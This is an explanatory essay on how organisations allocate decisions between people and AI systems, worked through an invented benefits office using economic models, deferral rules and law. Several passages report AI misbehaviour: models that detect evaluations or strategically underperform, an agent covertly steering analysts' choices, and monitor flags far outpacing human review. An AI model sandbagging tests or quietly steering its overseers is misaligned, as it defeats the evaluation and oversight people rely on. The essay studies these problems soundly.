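The choice of method can matter as much as the weights. If the invented office gives its four objectives equal weights, a weighted sum ranks D narrowly above C. VIKOR, with its usual settings, ranks C above D because D has the worst possible score on human decisions. Someone who picks a method from a software menu is therefore also deciding whether speed and low cost can make up for having almost no human decisions.

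*HugSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing AI models, notes that studies of this kind typically compare a small, fixed set of options on criteria predefined by experts. This would be a serious limitation in allocating decision authority, because it prevents analysts from following Keeney's advice to ask people what they value and use the answers to invent better options.

### Tables that replace the weights

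Organisations that have to classify dozens of tasks can't interview a board about each one, so they may use a table instead. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes one for teams that work with AI. It takes account of how well defined a task is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on that type of task so far. The table then assigns one of four tiers of autonomy:

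1. A person does the work with help from the AI.
2. The AI produces the work, and a person reviews all of it before delivery.
3. The AI produces the work, and a person checks a sample afterwards, initially 20%.
4. The AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits.

Some of its rows are:

| Task, and the AI's record on it | Minor consequences | Medium | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
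| Well defined, easy to check, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Fairly well defined and checkable, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |

An AI must complete at least 3 work cycles in tier 1, 5 in tier 2 and 8 in tier 3 before promotion from each tier. With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, that takes at least 32 weeks. A single critical error demotes the AI immediately. Bara designed this asymmetry to counteract premature delegation. It implies that trusting an AI too early is worse than trusting it too late, but the rules don't quantify the difference. Bara describes the thresholds as informed estimates, and nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

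The strongest judgment in the table is that an AI never gets past tier 2 on tasks with serious consequences, however good its record. Cost and delay aren't inputs to the table, so no saving of either can justify checking only a sample of the work on these tasks. The border between medium and serious also matters a great deal, because when someone reclassifies a task from medium to serious, the team goes from checking a fifth of the work by an AI with a mature record to checking all of it.

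In the invented office, a wrong refusal has legal and financial consequences, which Bara counts as serious. The table would therefore rule out C, where the program decides the clear claims alone. The option closest to tier 2 is B, where the program recommends and a caseworker decides. Compared with C, B costs 110 euros more per claim, takes 30 days longer and makes 20 more errors per 1,000, but a person who has read the file decides another 40% of claims. A team leader filling in the table would not see that, at the board's prices for errors and waiting, B is better than C only if each of those human decisions is worth more than about 1,070 euros, six times the value implied by the board's weights.

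Bara might fairly answer that review is supposed to catch errors, and that in B the caseworkers read only 70% of the files. But the table has no input for how well the reviewers do, and it treats a person's review as worth having whenever the stakes are high.

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing based on 30 interviews at nine companies, sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how bad a mistake would be).

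| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate | Consequential: automate within limits, with people handling exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: people experiment with AI | Strategic: people lead, with support from AI |

The briefing's main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company. Its AI agents resolve over 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. The company decided that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. It also made it a rule never to get a customer's price wrong, and used this rule to decide which interactions need a person.

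The two tables give different recommendations for a straightforward benefit claim. Because the claim is unambiguous but costly to get wrong, MIT CISR's grid would have the program decide and send exceptions to caseworkers, which is roughly option C. Bara's table would have a person review every decision. At the board's prices, C is better than B by about 360 euros per claim, but B could be better in an office whose reviewers caught most of the program's mistakes, and neither table shows whether an office's reviewers do.

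Tables have advantages. Bara estimates that classifying a team's tasks takes about 30 minutes per planning session, and colleagues who share a table will probably treat similar tasks alike. An office could keep these advantages by working out the trade-off once and using it to set the table's boundaries. Suppose that for one type of claim, a full review costs 60 euros and prevents 20 wrong decisions per 1,000. Leaving delay aside, the review pays for itself if avoiding a wrong decision is worth more than 3,000 euros, so the office could define "serious consequences" for that type of claim as anything above that amount.

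## Delegating when the machine's accuracy and aims are uncertain

Before the invented office's program has decided any real claims, the office can only estimate how the program will choose. The program may prove less accurate than it looked. It may also in effect aim at something slightly different from what the office wants, for example because its developers trained it on decisions by caseworkers under pressure to save money. Economists and philosophers have studied when it still makes sense to delegate to such an agent.

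### Buying information with a biased choice

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who starts with authority, and an agent who works for her. They have to choose a project, and at first neither knows what any project would bring. The agent finds out with probability e, which depends on his effort, and the principal finds out with probability p. Her favourite project would bring her B. His would bring her only αB, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. If only one of them is informed, the other does best to go along with that person's favourite, whoever has authority. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the principal can therefore expect

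pB + (1 − p)eαB if she keeps authority

eαB + (1 − e)pB if she delegates

If p and e stayed the same, delegating would lower the principal's expected payoff by p × e × (1 − α)B, because authority makes a difference only when both she and the agent are informed. But e is higher when the agent has authority, because he has less reason to find things out if she can overrule him. She gains from delegating when that extra effort is worth more to her than the control she loses. She never gains if p is at least α. With p at 0.9 and α at 0.8, for example, an agent with authority gives her on average 0.8B if he is informed and 0.9B if he is uninformed and follows her advice.

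*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating to an already better-informed agent with asking for his advice. The principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

A hypothetical example shows why. A manager has to set a grant, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 euros. Her adviser knows the right amount but always wants to pay 10 euros more. If he decides, the grant is always 10 euros too high. If he only advises, she will subtract something from any figure he names, so he will exaggerate, and she will subtract more. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the right amount is above or below 30. She then pays 65 or 15, and is wrong by 14.50 euros on average. The threshold is 30 because, when that is the right amount, he wants to pay 40, which is equally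 far from 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying. Delegating is better as long as he wants to overpay by less than 25 euros. At 25 or more, nothing he says is credible, but she can ignore him and pay 50, which is wrong by 25 euros on average.

This reasoning assumes that the manager knows the adviser's bias. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out that either arrangement can be better if the bias depends on something only the agent can observe. An office buying a program is often in that position, since it may not know whether the program leans towards refusing or granting.

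The principal can also delegate but remove some options. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory, where a manager could let a better-informed worker choose among all three projects or only some of them. With the experiment's payoffs, the manager should allow all three if the chance that their interests agree is above 70%, two if it is between 52% and 70%, and only one if it is below 52%. Managers did remove more options when a conflict was more likely. But the likelihood of a conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated at all, and they often kept authority and relied on what workers told them. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's.

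One restriction of this kind is the rule that the invented office's program may grant claims but not refuse them. It protects claimants from a program that refuses too readily, but the program could still strain the budget by granting claims too readily.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, although engineers often recommend keeping one. His result concerns agents who can adjust their proposals to the veto, so it may not apply to a program that would make the same proposal whether or not anyone could stop it.

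### Giving people authority so that they make an effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a principal who gives authority either to a person or to an AI. The AI learns what the projects would bring with probability p, without extra effort, and picks the principal's favourite. The person learns this with probability e, which takes some effort, and picks their own favourite. An informed AI therefore always makes the better choice for the principal, but she may still do better to let the person decide, because the person, unlike the AI, may need authority as motivation.

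The person gets b from their own favourite project and βb from the principal's, where β is between 0 and 1. If the AI has authority, the person's effort matters only when the AI is uninformed, so finding out is worth (1 − p)b. If the person has authority, it is worth (1 − βp)b, which is more unless the two want the same project. Let e₁ be the person's effort with authority and e₀ their effort without it. When p is less than α, the AI should have authority if

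(1 − p) / (1 − p/α) ≥ e₁/e₀

When p is at least α, the AI should always have authority. (The paper also prints a simpler condition for a special case, but it inverts the ratio of efforts and would give the AI authority every time.)

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5, b is 0.8, B is 1 and effort costs the person e²/2. If the AI is informed half the time, the person's effort is 0.6 with authority and 0.4 without it. The left side of the condition is 1.125 and the right side is 1.5, so the person should decide. If authority did not affect effort, the right side would be 1 and the AI should decide. The table shows what the principal can expect from AIs of different quality.

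| Chance that the AI is informed | If the person decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

An AI that is informed 20% of the time is worse than no AI at all, because the person puts in less effort and the AI doesn't make up for it. If the AI must have authority, the principal would rather have no AI than one that is informed half the time. The principal should hand over authority only when the AI is informed more than 87.5% of the time.

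Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could. It might even want what they call an antagonistic AI, whose choices the person working with it dislikes enough to work harder to prevent them. In an article by Miller (2020), Athey gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An unbiased AI might provoke them into reading every application so they could argue for their own candidates. That extra effort wouldn't help a company that wants to end the bias, but letting the AI overrule the managers would leave them unmotivated.

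Experimental evidence supports the effect on effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. According to an Innovation Growth Lab summary, recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the CVs and were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. The experiment varied the AI's quality but not who had authority, so it supports only half of the argument.

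An organisation could also pay people to make an effort, which Aghion and Tirole leave out of their basic model. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may sensibly accept an AI's answer despite being more likely to get it right themselves, if the improvement isn't worth the effort. It proposes a bonus for deciding independently. Paying for correct answers works less well, because *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost of sustaining any effort this way grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose checking a claim catches any error, but a caseworker will only do it if they expect to earn at least 2 euros more by checking. If the program errs on 5% of claims, the bonus for a correct decision must be at least 40 euros. If it errs on 0.5%, the bonus must be at least 400 euros.

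In the invented office, option B leads to 80 wrong decisions per 1,000 and option C to 60, even though caseworkers read 70% of the files in B and 30% in C. The effort argument favours B because it gives caseworkers authority over every claim, but the error estimates should already include any effect of authority on effort. The argument would change the choice only if the office had estimated the errors in B by watching caseworkers who had no authority.

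### What it takes to delegate every decision

Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how often the AI is informed, and that an informed AI chooses what is best for the principal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its principal is uncertain about the AI's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (which problems and options it can access).

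They begin with an agent that shares the principal's aims and differs only in its beliefs. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) had worked out when she should be willing to let such an agent make any decision at all on her behalf. She needs what they call total trust. For any unknown quantity X and any number t, learning that the agent's estimate of X is at least t must make her own estimate at least t:

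E(X | the agent's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

To see why, suppose the invented office would expect an investigation to recover only 300 euros after learning that the program's estimate was 500 or more. Then the office shouldn't delegate the choice between investigating and receiving a guaranteed 499 euros. The program would investigate whenever its estimate was 500 or more, and in those cases the office would rather have the 499.

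A principal can have total trust in an agent without adopting its beliefs. Suppose she thinks two outcomes are equally likely, and knows that a forecaster always gives a probability of 80% or 90% to the one that will happen. She should let the forecaster place any bet for her, even though hearing the forecast would make her surer of the outcome than the forecaster is.

If the agent's aims may differ from the principal's, the requirement is much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should be willing to delegate every problem only if she would agree with the agent after learning exactly what it believes and wants. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must share that strict preference. Whenever the agent considers one event more likely than another, she must also consider it at least as likely as the other.

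The proof constructs a decision problem that exposes any disagreement. Suppose that, with certain beliefs and aims, the program would refuse a type of claim that the office would rather grant. The problem offers two options that have the same result unless the program has those beliefs and aims, in which case one option grants the claim and the other refuses it. Delegating that choice can only do harm. The theorem therefore assumes that such artificial options are available. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, that it might choose either of two options it ranks equally, and that some acts guarantee a better result than others.

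An office that delegates only one kind of decision may never face an artificial choice like that, so it can tolerate much more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The principal thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent's forecast is 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't, so it always leans the right way but is far too cautious. At a price x of 0.55, she would refuse the bet, while the agent would accept it only when it was going to rain. At 0.45, she would always accept, while the agent would refuse on dry days. At 0.90, the agent would always refuse, although she would accept if she knew its forecast was 60%. But without the forecast she would have refused too, so she loses nothing by delegating. She should let the agent decide whatever the price, even though they would disagree about some of the bets.

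### Alice, Bob and the box

Herrmann and colleagues use a small example to show how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice can open a box or leave it closed. The box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and she gets 0 if she leaves it closed. The box is worth 2 on average, so if she decides alone, she opens it.

Bob can first look into a different box, which tells him one value that isn't in Alice's box. If that value is 8, Alice's box holds −5 or 3 and is worth −1 on average, so a Bob who shared her aims would leave it closed. He would open it otherwise. Across all cases, he would earn her 2.33 on average.

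But Bob's aims differ from Alice's. Opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 3 less to him than to her.

| What Bob rules out | Average of the remaining values | Bob shares Alice's aims | Opening is worth 4 more to Bob | Opening is worth 3 less to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves closed |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves closed | Opens | Leaves closed |
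| What Alice can expect | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

With the shift of +4, Bob always opens the box, so he doesn't use his information and Alice gets what she would have had anyway. With the shift of −3, he avoids every loss but also misses some of the 3s and 8s. Delegating gives Alice 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2.00 she can expect without it, so she should not delegate.

The paper overstates Alice's advantage over Bob because of an arithmetic error. It scores each decision-maker by the losses from wrong choices minus the gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −2.00. The paper gives Bob's gain as 32/12, but this omits two rows of its appendix table, which add 3 and 8 to the numerator. His gain should be 43/12, which changes his score from −0.92 to −1.83, so Alice still wins, but narrowly.

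Small differences in aims would not matter here, because any shift between −1.5 and +1 leaves Bob's choices unchanged and Alice would still get 2.33. She should delegate even if she isn't confident that Bob shares her aims, as long as there is more than a 20% chance that he does and the two shifts remain equally likely otherwise.

A second example in the paper is less convincing. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. If Alice decides herself, she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can again rule out one value, and charges 50 dollars. He judges amounts by their square roots, so losing 400 dollars is only four times as bad to him as losing 25. The paper calls him risk-averse and concludes that Alice should delegate because his caution protects her from the large loss. But giving large losses less weight can also make him reckless. When −400, 100 and 225 remain, he opens the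 box, while Alice would leave it closed because it is worth −25 dollars on average. In the paper's appendix table, where the fee is subtracted only when Bob opens the box, the amounts average to a loss of 2.08 dollars. Bob's choices are worth about 23 dollars to Alice before the fee, so she should delegate only if he charges less than that.

To isolate the effect of reach, the paper gives Bob the same beliefs and aims as Alice but access to more boxes. Alice can expect 0.67 from an average box among her three. Bob can also open two boxes that contain no losses, which raises his average to 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate even if Bob keeps up to 1.23 for himself. Herrmann and colleagues add that Alice could rationally delegate even to an agent that tries to minimise her payoff, if the worst option available to it is better for her than any of her own. But greater reach can also give an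 agent access to worse options. The invented office's program could search wage records overnight for people who qualify for a benefit and never claimed it, but it could also wrongly refuse thousands of people before anyone came to work.

### How far the assumptions hold

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both principal and agent maximise expected utility, but acknowledge that AI systems based on neural networks rarely do. Such a system may prefer option A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. They argue that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even with a rational, transparent agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one. This is plausible, and a system with inconsistent preferences cannot agree with a consistent principal about every pair of acts.

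The assumption matters less when the office delegates one kind of decision, because the office needs to know only what the program chooses and what the results are worth. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) takes this approach to AI agents that recommend purchases. The paper does not assume that an agent has intentions or a utility function, and counts an agent as misaligned if it recommends more expensive products on average to users whose data suggest they are rich. The office could similarly give the program pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's address, and see whether its decisions change.

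The principal also has to know how often each kind of problem will arise. Suppose that 10% of claims in the invented office involve unusual work histories. Under option D, 250 in 1,000 decisions on these claims are wrong, compared with 50 in 1,000 on other claims, which gives an overall rate of 70 in 1,000. If a recession raised the share of unusual claims to 30%, D would make 110 wrong decisions per 1,000, more than the 90 that caseworkers make now. D would still be more accurate if the new mix raised the caseworkers' own errors above 110 per 1,000.

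Testing can reduce this uncertainty, but a program may behave differently in a test than in use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) cites research in which leading language models detected that they were being evaluated, or strategically underperformed. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the principal learn from real decisions instead, by alternating between delegating and deciding without the machine, then increasingly favouring whichever has done better. They consider this less suitable as the stakes rise, since the principal learns about bad choices by suffering their consequences.

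### Uncertain weights as misalignment

The theory also assumes that the principal has a single utility function and knows it. An office with several objectives would have to build that function by weighting them, and the weights people give can vary with how they are asked. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites evidence that people differ substantially in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that this affects the results when the agent decides for them. A program can therefore follow the stated weights perfectly and still be misaligned with what the office cares about.

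Suppose the invented office lets the program order extra checks on claims. The cost per wrong decision prevented varies from check to check, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20,000 euros. The board's weights imply that avoiding a wrong decision is worth 11,300 euros, so the program orders every check that costs less than that. If the board would settle on 9,300 euros after thinking longer, the program wastes money on checks that cost between 9,300 and 11,300. These are a tenth of all checks, and each loses 1,000 euros on average, so the average loss over all checks is 100 euros per wrong decision that they could prevent. If the board would instead settle on 5,300 euros, the program would wrongly order three-tenths of the checks and lose an average of 3,000 euros on each. The average loss over all checks would then be 900 euros, nine times as much for an error three times as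 large.

The loss is the same whether the program misapplies the right price or correctly applies a wrong one. If the right price is equally likely to be 9,300 or 13,300 euros, the office loses 100 euros either way, the same as with a program known to be 2,000 euros off. If the program might also, for unrelated reasons, apply a price 2,000 euros too high or too low, the two errors cancel half the time. The rest of the time they add up to 4,000 euros and the office loses 400 euros, so the average loss doubles to 200 euros.

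This alone does not justify keeping the decision with caseworkers, who also act on some price, usually without stating it. If their price is typically 4,000 euros off, their decisions lose 400 euros on average, and the office should prefer the program despite doubts about the weights.

Sometimes two groups disagree, so there is no single right value to find. If the board and the claimants rank two acts in opposite orders, no program can agree with both. Under the conditions of Herrmann and colleagues' theorem, at least one group will then have some decision it would rather not delegate.

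The office can start delegating before it agrees on exactly how much avoiding a wrong decision is worth. If everyone accepts that the value is between 9,300 and 13,300 euros, the program should order every check that costs less than 9,300 euros and none that costs more than 13,300. That rule settles 80% of the checks, and the program could pass the others to a person.

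## Referring cases to people, and whether their review is real

Referral gives a program authority over some cases and a person authority over the rest, so an organisation needs a rule for which cases to refer. Suppose the invented benefits office also makes small one-off payments, for instance to replace a broken cooker, and its program can estimate the probability p that it will decide each claim correctly. A caseworker decides a referred claim correctly with probability h. A review costs c, a wrong decision costs L, and the board values a claimant being heard by a person at b.

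If the program decides, the office can expect to lose (1 − p)L. If a caseworker decides, it can expect to lose (1 − h)L + c − b. The office should therefore refer the claim if

p < h − (c − b)/L

For these small payments, the board puts the cost of an error at 1,000 euros, well below the 11,300 euros that its weights imply for ordinary claims. Caseworkers are right 92% of the time, and a review costs 40 euros. The threshold is therefore 0.92 − 40/1,000 = 0.88 if being heard has no value of its own, and 0.91 if being heard is worth 30 euros. The table shows what the office gains or loses by referring a claim.

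| Program's chance of being right | Claims per 1,000 | Gain per referral if being heard is worth nothing | Gain if it is worth 30 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | −100 euros | −70 euros |
| 0.90 | 200 | −20 euros | +10 euros |
| 0.85 | 160 | +30 euros | +60 euros |
| 0.60 | 40 | +280 euros | +310 euros |

A caseworker would make two more correct decisions than the program in every 100 claims in the second row. That improvement is worth only 20 euros per claim, which is less than the review costs.

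If b is larger than c, the threshold is higher than h, and the office would send some claims to a caseworker who is less accurate than the program. That is consistent if the board values a hearing that much. For ordinary claims, a human decision is worth 179 euros under the board's weights, and a caseworker costs about 200 euros. Errors are so expensive that this difference puts the threshold only 0.2 percentage points below h, so the office should refer almost every claim that a caseworker would decide more accurately.

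The rule works only if p is right. For example, about 90% of the claims to which the program gives a 90% chance must turn out to be correct. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) distinguishes an AI's reported confidence from its reliability, and argues that trust should rest mainly on evidence from outside the system, such as its record in validation tests.

### Learning when to defer

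Rejection learning, an older approach, let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the error a particular person would probably make on that case, and called the result learning to defer. Suppose a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass them to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide. The person's expected error, h, differs from case to case, and the two methods are equivalent only if it is the same on every case.

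Madras and colleagues added a second objective, a penalty for differences between groups in the rates of false positives and false negatives. A coefficient sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and designers have the same problem choosing it as they would any other weight. If a judge is biased against one group, a less biased model can defer to the judge less often on that group's cases. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, deferring made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

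Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that to make the fewest errors, a model should defer whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. Except in ties, this is the rule above with c and b set to zero, and they note that a penalty for each review is easy to add. Their training method treats "defer" as an extra answer that counts as correct whenever the expert was right.

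The model therefore learns what to predict and when to defer at the same time. This helps when the model is too simple to do well on every kind of case, because it can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. If caseworkers in the invented office are good at unusual work histories, the program would do better to learn the ordinary ones thoroughly than to learn both moderately well.

### When reviewers are busy

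When a caseworker has a full desk, taking another claim delays someone else's. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of deferring. Their system refers a query if the model's accuracy on such queries is below 1 − M/cₑ, where cₑ is the cost of an error and M is the cost of a review plus the expected cost of lengthening the queue. They assume that experts are always right, so this is the same rule with h = 1, b = 0 and M in place of c.

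In the invented office, the board prices delay at 3 euros a day, so a 20-day queue for a caseworker would add about 60 euros to the cost of each review. That would lower the threshold from 0.88 to 0.82, even before counting the delay to claims that arrive later. Lowering the threshold uses caseworkers' time well, but whether a person reviews a claim may then depend on how busy the office was that week.

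AI companies already face a severe shortage of reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

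The office finds out whether the program was right only when a caseworker reviews the claim. If the program does well on its first few reviewed claims of some type, the office might stop referring that type and never discover that the early results were luck. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose guards against this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the true figure as reviews accumulate, so it refers more claims at first. In tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking account of the queue reduced costs when experts couldn't keep up, but made no difference when they finished each review before the next query arrived.

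*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) presents a method for referring cases that allows for experts who go off shift or become less accurate as they tire. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both the expert and the information the expert receives, to minimise the losses from errors plus the fees for the expert and the information. An office could use the same idea to decide whether to show a caseworker the program's recommendation.

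### If reviewers follow the program

The formula treats h as a property of the caseworker, but h may depend on what the program has recommended. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its model does not cover changes in experts' behaviour.

Suppose caseworkers in the invented office see the program's recommendation and, half the time, accept it without judging the claim themselves. With a threshold of 0.88, the office refers 200 of every 1,000 claims, and the program would be right on 80% of those. The caseworkers' accuracy on them, h, falls from 0.92 to 0.86, halfway to the program's 0.80. This lowers the threshold to 0.82, so the 160 claims in the table's third row are no longer worth referring. If the office still refers them, the total gain from referral falls from 16,000 to 4,000 euros per 1,000 claims.

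The figure of 0.86 is an average over easier and harder claims. If f is the share of claims on which caseworkers simply follow the program, their accuracy on a claim is fp + (1 − f)h, and the rule becomes

p < h − (c − b)/((1 − f)L)

With f at 0.5 and b at zero, this gives a more exact threshold of 0.84. As f approaches 1, fewer claims are worth referring. If f is 1, referral is worthwhile only if b is larger than c, and it is hard to see why a claimant should value being heard by someone who will do whatever the program recommends.

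Poor review is therefore a reason to refer fewer claims, which gives the program even more authority. The alternative is to improve the review. Restoring the caseworkers' independence would be worth up to 60 euros per referred claim, so the office could afford to have them record their own judgment before they see the recommendation.

Caseworkers who follow the program also distort the evidence about its accuracy. If they follow it on half of the claims where it is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes on the rest are independent of its mistakes, they will agree with it on about 90% of these claims. An office that treats their decisions as correct would conclude that the program is right about 90% of the time. Because that is above the original threshold of 0.88, the office would stop referring these claims and lose its chance to discover the mistake.

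### What people do with a machine's advice

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why review might deteriorate. She observed that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and that operators lose skills they rarely use. She also noted the irony that operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the task needs more skill than usual. Referral has a similar effect because it leaves caseworkers with only the hard claims.

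Some evidence of such skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but a drop of that size would matter to patients.

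*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI decide together, though it is now somewhat old. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person received input from an AI and then made the final decision. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

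AI has improved a lot since 2023, so the second case must now be much more common. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final decision will reduce accuracy on more tasks than it did in those experiments. But a good referral rule sends people only the cases they handle better than the AI, so the results aren't evidence against referral in general.

More recent experiments have looked at choices that have no single right answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Anthropic also makes the AI agent used in the trial. Fifty professional analysts worked through a realistic data analysis with the agent and then recommended a policy. On four choices of method, a coin toss covertly determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared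 with about 50% expected if they had ignored the agent.

More than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's influence on the final policy recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

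The trial is strong evidence that an agent can settle such choices while a person formally makes them. It doesn't show that the analysts were careless, because both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly for its side. A persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. The trial also doesn't give a value for f in the formula, because following good advice on a judgment call is different from overlooking an error. The result is still troubling for an office, because whoever configures the agent could influence thousands of decisions in the same direction.

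People don't always follow advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible lottery prize to donate. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. They may have been harder to sway because the money was their own and they had stated a preference before the conversation. But everyone who received advice had stated a preference first, so the experiment can't show whether that made a difference.

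Expertise may not protect people either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but an office shouldn't assume that its best caseworkers are immune. In another study, manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' valuations of houses as much as they influenced students', but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

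### Finding out whether review is real

Reviewers may not notice that they are following a machine, so asking them is a poor test of whether their review is real. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the genuine ones and counting how many of the flawed ones reviewers override. US airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays.

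The hypothetical office could add 100 wrong recommendations to its caseworkers' queue and withdraw them before they affected anyone. Caseworkers who judged every claim independently would correct about 92. If they corrected only 46, the office could infer that they follow the program half the time and use that rate in the formula. It would also have to count how often they overturn correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The test would probably overstate how independently caseworkers normally judge claims, since people take more care when they suspect they are being tested.

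Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure a person's causal influence. Their measure is roughly the share of the initial uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know everything the machine did. Suppose the invented program recommends refusing half of all claims, and caseworkers overturn 5% of its grants and 5% of its refusals. The caseworkers' share of responsibility is then about 29%. It falls to about 8% if they overturn 1% of each, and to zero if they never overturn anything.

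Douer and Meyer apply the model to autonomous weapons and conclude that people's share is often low even when they perform major functions, so a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" can be misleading. But the model measures how much people influence decisions, not how well they decide. A caseworker who tossed a coin for each claim would score 100%. A low score can also mean that the program is usually right and the caseworker agrees after checking properly. Planted errors can distinguish that caseworker from one who never checks.

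### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Refusing someone a benefit has legal effects, so an office whose caseworkers merely sign a program's refusals needs to know whether a signature is enough to stop the decision from being "solely" automated.

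European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that a token human review is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score automatically and a lender draws strongly on that score, even though the lender has the formal authority to decide.

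The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions, provided that people can learn about the decision, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would cover the invented office's sickness claims. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

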